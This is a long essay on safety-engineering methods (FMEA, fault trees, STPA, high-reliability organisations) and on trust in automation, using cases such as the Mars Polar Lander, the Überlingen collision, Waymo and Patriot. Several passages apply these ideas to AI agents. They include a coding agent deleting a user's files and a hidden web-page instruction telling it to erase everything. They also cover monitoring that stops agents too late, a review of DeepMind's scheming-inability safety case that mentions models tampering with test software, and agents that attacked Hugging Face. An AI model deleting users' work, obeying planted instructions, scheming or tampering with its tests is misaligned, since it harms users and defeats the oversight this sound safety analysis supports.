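Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For a relief valve, the analyst would note that it can stick open, stick shut or leak, then trace how each failure would affect the neighbouring parts and the whole system. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The product can be misleading, because a catastrophic failure that is very unlikely and easy to detect might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, while a nuisance scores 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. A bigger weakness is that the analyst usually considers one failure at a time, so FMEA is better suited to a snapped cable than to several small faults that happen together.

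A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works out what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those events. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The analyst stops at events simple enough to have a known probability and uses those probabilities to calculate the probability of the accident.

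Take a ship like the Royal Majesty, and let the accident be that it leaves its track without an alarm. This requires a wrong GPS position and a silent position alarm. The position can be wrong because the antenna cable parts or because the receiver breaks. With invented probabilities for one voyage, the tree gives:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Antenna cable parts | 0.004 |
| Receiver breaks | 0.001 |
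| Position is wrong (OR gate) | about 0.005 |
| Alarm stays silent when it should sound | 0.01 |
| Ship leaves its track without an alarm (AND gate) | 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 |

That is one voyage in 20,000. But the last line assumes that the alarm is no more likely to stay silent when the position is wrong. In general, the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B *given* A. On the Royal Majesty, the parted cable also defeated the alarm by leaving it to compare two estimates of the same kind, so the probability of silence given a parted cable was close to 1. With every part as reliable as before, the total becomes 0.004 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00401, or about one voyage in 250, which is 80 times the earlier figure.

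Weaker links between failures also raise the risk. If two pumps each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently, both are out of order one time in 10,000. If one in twenty of each pump's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, both are out of order nearly six times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures and add them to the tree as separate events, which corrects the calculation for the links they know about.

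Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected FMEA and fault trees for a study of AI coding agents. They argue that FMEA is poorly suited to risks that come from interactions, and that fault trees trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event. The criticism of fault trees is slightly unfair, because an analyst can include a design error in the tree as easily as a broken pump, and analysts had done almost exactly this in the case that critics of these methods often cite.

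### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, but nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as software that shut down the descent engines too early.

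Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, so that the software could cut the engines on touchdown. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and in tests the jolt usually produced a false signal lasting 5 to 33 thousandths of a second. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a landing after two positive readings in a row, but it would act on that record only below 40 metres. At that height it checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensors passed, but the record of a landing was still in memory because no code had cleared it. The engines would then have stopped at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

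The engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals. They started reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload steady, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. The system requirements said not to use the readings until the lander was near the surface, but the software specification did not include that requirement. Neither document mentioned the false signals, so the programmers did not test for them.

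Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, treats accidents like this as evidence that reliability and safety are different. A car that won't start, for example, is unreliable but harmless. Slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, make the same distinction using the lander, where the accident could happen without any part breaking.

The board had little doubt about this cause, but without flight data it could not rule out others. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times the false signals would have stopped the engines. The software met its own specification but not the system's, so whether everything worked as specified depends on which one is meant. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, attributes the fault to logic that "was not properly implemented".

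People had also foreseen the failure. After JPL lost another Mars spacecraft that September, more than 50 of its senior experts drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. A test of the whole system could have caught the mistake, but the sensors were miswired and nobody repeated the test, according to *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, also published by SpaceNews.

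### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson instead treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint on what the system does. For the lander, the constraint is that the engines must not stop while it is in the air. She goes as far as saying, in *Making Automation Work* in Communications of the ACM, that there is no such thing as operator error, because designers too often overlook important factors. That is hard to accept in the case of an officer who reported a buoy he had not seen, but it explains why her method covers both people and machines.

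The method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out how to use it on a real project. It has four steps:

1. The analyst names the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough. Engines off at 40 metres is a hazard, and the crash is the loss. Turning a hazard round gives a constraint.
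2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the thing it controls, called its process model.
3. For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. There are four kinds: the controller does not give a command that is needed; gives one that causes harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or applies it for too long.
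4. The analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a correct command might have no effect.

According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the lander's unsafe control action was a command to disable the thrusters in the air. The process model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground because the feedback included a touchdown signal caused by the vibration of the legs.

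STPA partly avoids Perrow's counting problem because a system has far fewer commands than combinations of faults. Three controllers with ten commands each produce 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 cases to consider, compared with 161,700 ways for three parts out of 100 to fail together. As *RL-STPA* (2026) points out, STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst only needs to establish that a command could cause harm, without estimating probabilities.

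The fourth step brings back some of the problem, since an unsafe command can have any number of causes. Thomas, who teaches the method at MIT, has proposed a more formal way to build scenarios. Its goals, listed in his slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), include helping new practitioners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. An incomplete set of scenarios can be enough if the constraint holds whatever the cause.

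### An agent that can delete files

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers let coding agents act with little oversight and accept the risk that the agents will accidentally delete files. Suppose a user asks such an agent to free up disk space. The loss is that the user's work is gone for good. The hazard is that a file the user needs has no surviving copy, and the constraint is that the agent must never remove the last copy of such a file.

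The control structure is short. The user gives the agent instructions, and the agent sends commands to the file system. The file system returns lists of files and error messages, and the agent reports to the user. The command to delete can be unsafe in all four ways:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves old files in place, the disk fills up and the nightly backup fails |
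| Given when it causes harm | The agent deletes the only copy of a set of results |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the originals before it has finished copying them to another disk |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent goes on deleting beyond the folder the user named |

One loss scenario for the third row is that the copying program reports success as soon as it starts, so the agent's process model is wrong. Another is that the second disk is full and the error message goes to a log that the agent does not read. In a scenario for the second row, the user asks the agent to remove "old" files, meaning last year's drafts, but the agent goes by the date of the last change and picks data that nobody had needed to edit.

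A better solution than fixing each of these is to have the file system move anything the agent deletes to a holding area for 30 days, and to give the agent no permission to empty it. That protects the user in all these scenarios and in others the analyst never thought of, such as a hidden instruction on a web page telling the agent to erase everything. However, it makes the backup failure in the first row more likely, because files in the holding area still take up space and the disk fills sooner. Somebody then has to decide when to empty the holding area.

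Doshi and colleagues propose sorting an agent's actions into those to block, require, allow without asking, or allow only with the user's confirmation. A separate program would check each action before the agent took it, so safety would not depend on the agent following instructions. Their example is an agent that reschedules meetings and might tell a user's colleagues about a private medical appointment. They used software to check every possible sequence of steps up to a set length, and found that such leaks could occur without the rules but not with them.

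This was a formal model of an agent with three tools, and they had not yet built the checking program. They also recommend narrow agents over general-purpose ones, because the wider an agent's task, the harder it is to state precisely what the agent must not do. Many of the agents that people most want to use are general-purpose, as were the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a larger system, an AI company whose own agents write its code. One unsafe control action they identified is safety staff shutting down an agent too late, after it has done harm. This can happen without any part failing. The staff may recognise the problem but need approval to act, or the alert may be waiting in a queue. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended, so the delay is built into the design. But the analysis models a generic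 company from public documents, and nobody has checked it against operating records. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly have identified different hazards.

### How STPA compares with older methods

*STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, claims that STPA identifies more causes than traditional techniques do, many of which involve no failed part. Independent comparisons only partly support this claim.

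Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Those using STPA found a wider range of software safety requirements but needed more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, used FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system that they had already analysed with STPA. The two methods gave similar results.

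Students are not experienced analysts, and a comparison on one car system could easily have come out differently on another. Both studies also measure a method mainly by what its users find, which leaves out the hazards that every method missed, and a longer list may contain more trivial items. Neither study was designed to measure whether systems designed with STPA have fewer accidents, which would be better evidence.

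STPA is also slow and expensive. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says that cost, rather than value, limits its use. One response is to have a language model do part of the work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest loss scenarios, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. Such a tool therefore needs its own analysis, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* provides one. The hazards it covers include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the results.

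### Organisations that seldom fail

A constraint holds only while people maintain it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company's controls could weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff grant exceptions, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and review more and more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

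Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which were complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. Roberts suggested asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't. If the answer was in the tens of thousands, she called the organisation a high-reliability organisation.

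The psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe, later described what such organisations have in common. Their members treat small anomalies as symptoms of wider trouble and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to front-line work and practise recovering from errors. In a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, staff had got used to a hot drain pipe and expected to find a valve or two out of position.

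Passing decisions to the expert is also a reply to Perrow, who doubted that an organisation could combine central control with freedom for operators on the spot. An aircraft carrier's crew changes how it works as the situation changes. The chain of command runs the ship, but a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing.

The research has an obvious weakness because the Berkeley group picked organisations for their good records. To show that these habits prevent accidents, someone would have to find out how many organisations had the same habits and failed anyway. Carrier crews also practise all the time and see the results of their decisions within seconds, so they have much more to learn from than people who rarely see their mistakes.

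### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the US military's control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, focusing on how close it had come to an accidental nuclear war. The case seemed to support the high-reliability researchers, since the military had spent heavily on safety and no such war had occurred.

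On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

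In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber in the area so that its crew could confirm whether anyone had attacked the base's early-warning radar. This extra check created a new way to get a false warning. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, it might have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders could have mistaken the loss for a Soviet attack.

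Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Backups had interacted in unexpected ways, and secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning from its near misses. This is strong evidence that money and discipline are not enough, but weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable, because a defender of high-reliability theory can point to the officer in the car. Both sides accept that complex, tightly coupled systems can produce accidents of this kind. They disagree over whether a good organisation can keep catching them, and a few decades without a disaster can't settle that.

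### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind claimed that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers had not intended. Google DeepMind argued that to do severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be able both to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and to understand and exploit its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

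Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company. Two of them also worked on the study of coding agents by Carlucci and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

One of their criticisms is that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness posed much the same problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A more damaging objection is that severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody was trying to hide anything. If a model could do similar damage by mistake, even the best tests of stealth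 would not detect the danger.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that testing the product is not enough without assurance about the process and organisation behind it. They give four reasons:

- Developers keep updating their models, and tests of one version don't cover the next unless somebody controls and retests the changes.
- The test software may be faulty, or a model used inside the company may be able to tamper with it.
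- Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure if nobody has the authority to stop them.
- The people who run the tests may lack the necessary skills, or work in a company that doesn't learn from its mistakes.

Proponents of this view support it mainly by pointing to established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The Mars Polar Lander is a good example of what they mean. The project had to reach Mars for about half the cost of an earlier lander, and JPL's line managers could see almost none of the work. Its engineers ran a test that could have exposed the fault, but the sensors were miswired, and nobody made sure they repeated the test.

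The review does not show, or claim to show, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the safety case as a basis for releasing a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or meant it only as research. Some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. Sagan and the high-reliability researchers also disagree about which features make an organisation safe, so this is less certain than the reviewers imply. Their point about updates is much harder to answer, because a test examines only the model as it was at the time.

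### The model behind the analysis

Barrett and colleagues complain that the safety case did not include a model of the system. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the trained network or also its tools, memory and safeguards, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use it. They needed to know this to judge whether the list of hazards was complete.

STPA has the same dependence, because the analyst works through the commands in the control structure and will miss unsafe control actions that involve a connection left out of the diagram. In the Hugging Face incident, an analyst might well have drawn the shared software service as a one-way arrow to the agents, which would not have shown that the agents could use it to send messages to each other. An analyst who started from the constraint that agents must stay isolated would have had a reason to check everything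 the agents shared, but only if someone had thought of communication between agents as a hazard.

Even the holding area for deleted files, which works without a list of causes, depends on the analyst's assumptions about how files are lost. An agent that saves an empty document over a finished one destroys the user's work without deleting a file, so the holding area will have no copy to restore.

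## The case for trusting the system

Keeping a person in charge is the usual remedy for failures that analysts miss, but people who favour trusting the system doubt that it helps as much as it seems to. Some failures are over before anyone can act, so Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to them. When there is time to act, the person may overrule a correct decision by the machine or approve a mistake. People may also pay less attention when they share a job with a machine than when they do all of it themselves.

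### What a human check adds

Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision with probability m. A person reviews every decision, catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules a share f of the right ones. The review changes the error rate from m to m(1 − c) + (1 − m)f, because some of the machine's errors get through and the reviewer adds new ones. The review therefore reduces errors only if f is less than mc / (1 − m).

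If a machine is wrong once in 100 decisions and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only by overruling fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. If engineers improve the machine until it is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, that limit falls to about one in 20,000. Few people are that careful, so a reviewer who used to help can begin to add more errors than they remove, even if they are as good at the job as before.

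This treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If missing a wrong decision does K times as much harm as overruling a right one, the limit is K times higher. With K at 1,000, the reviewer of the improved machine can overrule one right decision in 20 and still do more good than harm. The argument against human checks is therefore strong for routine decisions and for urgent ones where hesitation is dangerous, but weak for decisions that could be disastrous and can wait.

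A reviewer who catches almost nothing can still do harm, because other people become less careful. Managers who believe someone is checking the output may release a system earlier or spend less on testing it.

### The collision over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew followed an automatic warning and the other followed a controller's instructions. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flights in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

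A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying freight and two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed. A controller in Zurich was handling them alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a late Airbus from a second workstation with its own radio frequency. Technicians doing maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times but could not get through.

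Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be at their closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, TCAS at this height warns of traffic 48 seconds before the closest point and commands the crew to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. The designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, without asking a controller.

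| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's captain obeys within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
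| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed forward again when the controller repeated his instruction. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was coming from the left. He missed the Boeing crew's report because the Airbus crew was calling him at the same time. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

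Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. But the BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either set of instructions would have been enough on its own, so the accident does not by itself show that TCAS's commands were better than the controller's.

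The BFU had other reasons for putting TCAS first. TCAS issues a command only when the controller's normal methods have failed, and any discussion uses up time that the crew needs. The controller does not know what TCAS has commanded until a pilot tells him. The Zurich controller was also working from a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds, so it updated only about three times between the first command and the collision.

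TCAS itself had a weakness. It could reverse its commands if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. These two were descending at almost the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its commands. Engineers had already developed a modification that, in Eurocontrol's simulation, would have reversed them in time to avoid the collision, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed.

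### The rule that followed

Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator taught its pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. The manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions came first. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots free to use their best judgement.

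In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to give TCAS commands priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's council adopted stronger rules on 13 March 2003, which took effect on 27 November. Pilots must follow a TCAS command and must not manoeuvre against it. Controllers were already supposed not to try to change an aircraft's flight path once its crew had reported such a command.

Under this rule the pilot still flies the aircraft by hand but gives up discretion for less than a minute. The rule also works only if everyone obeys it. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command and died because the other crew did the opposite of what theirs commanded. This is a reason to obey strictly when machines coordinate several people, but it applies less clearly when a machine advises one person.

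There had been a warning in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, while the crew of a DC-10 obeyed TCAS and also descended. The pilots saw each other and swerved, and nine people on the 747 suffered serious injuries. According to the FAA, the Japanese investigators' recommendations reached ICAO a few weeks after the Überlingen collision. The authorities demanded more trust in TCAS, and engineers also made it more reliable with a new version in 2008 that could reverse its commands in more situations.

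### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats too little trust in a machine, like that of the Tupolev's crew, and too much, like that of the Royal Majesty's officers, as two forms of the same problem. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a machine and still not rely on it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on.

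Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See add two refinements:

- Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a machine that fails every day almost as much as one that fails once a year.
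- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The Royal Majesty's officers had good reason to trust the autopilot to hold a track, but not to trust the position it was using after the antenna cable parted.

Trust can rest on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A pilot might trust TCAS because it has usually been right, because it coordinates with the TCAS in the other aircraft, and because its designers meant it for when a controller has failed. The Tupolev's manual misled its crew mainly about purpose, because it described TCAS as an extra instrument when it was meant as a last resort.

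People also infer one kind of information from another, for example by assuming that a system with a good record works by a sound process. Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See report that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile. Complacency about a complex system is trust of this sort, because the operator knows how the system has performed and has to guess the rest. Lee and See do not regard such trust as a mistake in itself. They think trust is most useful where a full understanding is impractical, which is also where people have the most trouble calibrating it.

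Much of their review draws on studies of colleagues, managers and romantic partners, so applying it to machines is partly an analogy. A machine has no motives, so its purpose is what its designers intended it to do. Their intention is still worth knowing, especially if they built the machine for a different job from the one it is doing now.

### Sharing the driving

Around 2012, Google's self-driving project let employees use cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping at motorway speed. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under the name Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that this was why the company had dropped driver assistance. It decided to build only cars that needed no driver to take over.

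That anecdote comes from a company with an interest in the conclusion, but Tesla's experience with Autopilot points the same way. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote an email in which Tesla's president admitted missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added alerts and other controls. Four months later, the regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

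These findings support Google's view of how drivers behave, but they do not show that partial automation is more dangerous than none. A crash count cannot show this without the miles driven and a comparison with similar cars that people drove unaided. The type of assistance also matters. With automatic emergency braking, the person still drives and the system brakes if they fail to, so nobody has to monitor a machine that rarely needs intervention.

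Airliners are a better counterexample, since pilots and automation have shared control for decades with an excellent safety record. Airbus designs its aircraft to block commands that would exceed safe limits, while Boeing lets the pilot override the limits. Kahn and colleagues regard both designs as safe when the maker applies them consistently and explains them to crews. Handing control from the autopilot to the crew can still go badly. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Pilots are also far better trained than drivers, who may learn about a new feature from the notes for a software update.

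### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can advise a car that is unsure what to do, but the car handles emergencies itself. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded about 271 million miles of this kind in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compared its crashes with those expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

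| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied number expected | Implied number that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two figures in each row. There were only about three serious crashes, so chance could have affected the result. Allowing for chance in that number alone, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still very large.

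The results have also been steady. An earlier paper, which Waymo summarised, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. If the early results had been luck, they would probably have worsened as the miles accumulated.

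Waymo carried out these analyses itself. Quartz (2026) reports that the research, some of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer-reviewed, and that federal safety authorities receive the fleet's crash data. This reporting makes it hard to hide a serious crash, but outsiders still depend on the company for much of the comparison. Waymo has shown some restraint by making no comparison for Atlanta or Mountain View in September 2025, because it had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025).

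Analysts cited by Quartz object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain road. The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. It is the right standard for judging whether replacing typical drivers would reduce injuries, but someone choosing between Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver would need a different one.

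The figures also do not compare Waymo's cars with the same cars supervised by a safety driver, so they cannot show that removing the driver made the cars safer. But they do show that a system can perform very well without a person ready to take over, so such a person is not always necessary.

### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for incoming missiles, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three airmen.

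Patriot can fire by itself unless an operator stops it, or it can identify a target and wait for an operator to approve the shot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and, for ballistic missiles, cited the short time operators have to decide. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and attributed the shootings to a chain of human and machine failures. It found the operating philosophy, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. It also said operators had learned in training to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack.

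According to Kahn and colleagues, rote drills and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged operators towards "trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was waiting for approval and a person confirmed the wrong target. Both sides of the argument can use these incidents, because the operators trusted the system more than they should have, but the human check also gave only the appearance of control and failed to catch the error.

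The operators' trust was also too general. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, while Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, recognises every missile, and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of the objects it tracks, but 10 of the 20 it labels as missiles are friendly aircraft. An operator could reasonably trust this system as a whole and still doubt every missile alert, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity.

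The US Navy's Aegis system has much the same automatic functions, but the Navy relies more on its crews. Several qualified sailors work to identify a radar contact, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, and advised sending aircraft to the contact if there was time.

This did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. A handful of accidents in different wars cannot show which service's practice is safer, but they do show that scepticism towards the machine is not a sufficient safeguard.

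### How a system earns trust

A system's record is good evidence if it includes many trials under conditions like those it will face next. Waymo's record meets this standard for the streets where its cars drive. Patriot's successes in 1991 were much less relevant to its use in 2003, because they came against missiles, and the main danger in 2003 was that it would fire on the many friendly aircraft in the sky. The rarer a failure is, the more trials are needed to support a claim of safety.

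Failures also have to be visible, or a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed them. A car crash is hard to miss, but errors in the UK Post Office's accounting software looked like missing money. Kahn and colleagues recount how 736 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted because officials found widespread theft easier to believe than a faulty system. Each prosecution could have seemed to confirm that the software was catching thieves.

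Trust based on past performance also requires that the surroundings stay stable and that the system not change without its users' knowledge. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down, and did not explain it properly to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots' long experience with earlier 737s had not prepared them for the new software. Boeing was also overconfident, since the crews did not react as its safety assessment had assumed.

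Finally, the possible harm has to be limited. A TCAS command produces a short climb or descent, and a single robotaxi crash can injure only a limited number of people. Harm is harder to limit if every car runs the same software, because one faulty update could cause crashes across the fleet before anyone withdrew it.

| Condition | If the system is new | If it is often updated | If its use is open-ended |
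|---|---|---|---|
| Many comparable trials | Fails, since there is no record | Holds only as far as the old version resembles the new one | Fails for any task unlike earlier ones |
| Visible failures | Uncertain, because nobody yet knows what to look for | Weakens if an update brings a new kind of failure | Often fails where there is no agreed right answer |
| Stable surroundings | Can hold if the setting is familiar | Fails for users who do not know what changed | Fails, because users keep changing the setting |
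| Bounded harm | Holds if designers restrict the system | Fails if a bad update reaches every copy at once | Fails unless permissions stay narrow |

Frequent updates don't have to destroy trust in a system. Waymo accumulated its miles over years of development, so its record is partly evidence of how well the company tests changes before releasing them. Someone who trusts the latest version is trusting the company to keep testing changes as well as it has. This is reasonable while the changes are modest, but the old miles would be much less informative after a redesign of the sensor system or a move to icy roads.

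Bounded harm is the only one of these conditions that designers of a new system can largely provide from the start. They can limit where the system operates, what it can reach and which of its actions are irreversible, then loosen those limits as evidence comes in. A general-purpose AI agent that approves its own actions depends heavily on such limits, since it may meet none of the other conditions. If deleted files were kept for 30 days, for example, a user could trust the agent with a disk before knowing how often it makes mistakes. But the limits have to work, unlike the isolation that OpenAI had planned for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

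## The case for slowing the system to a human pace

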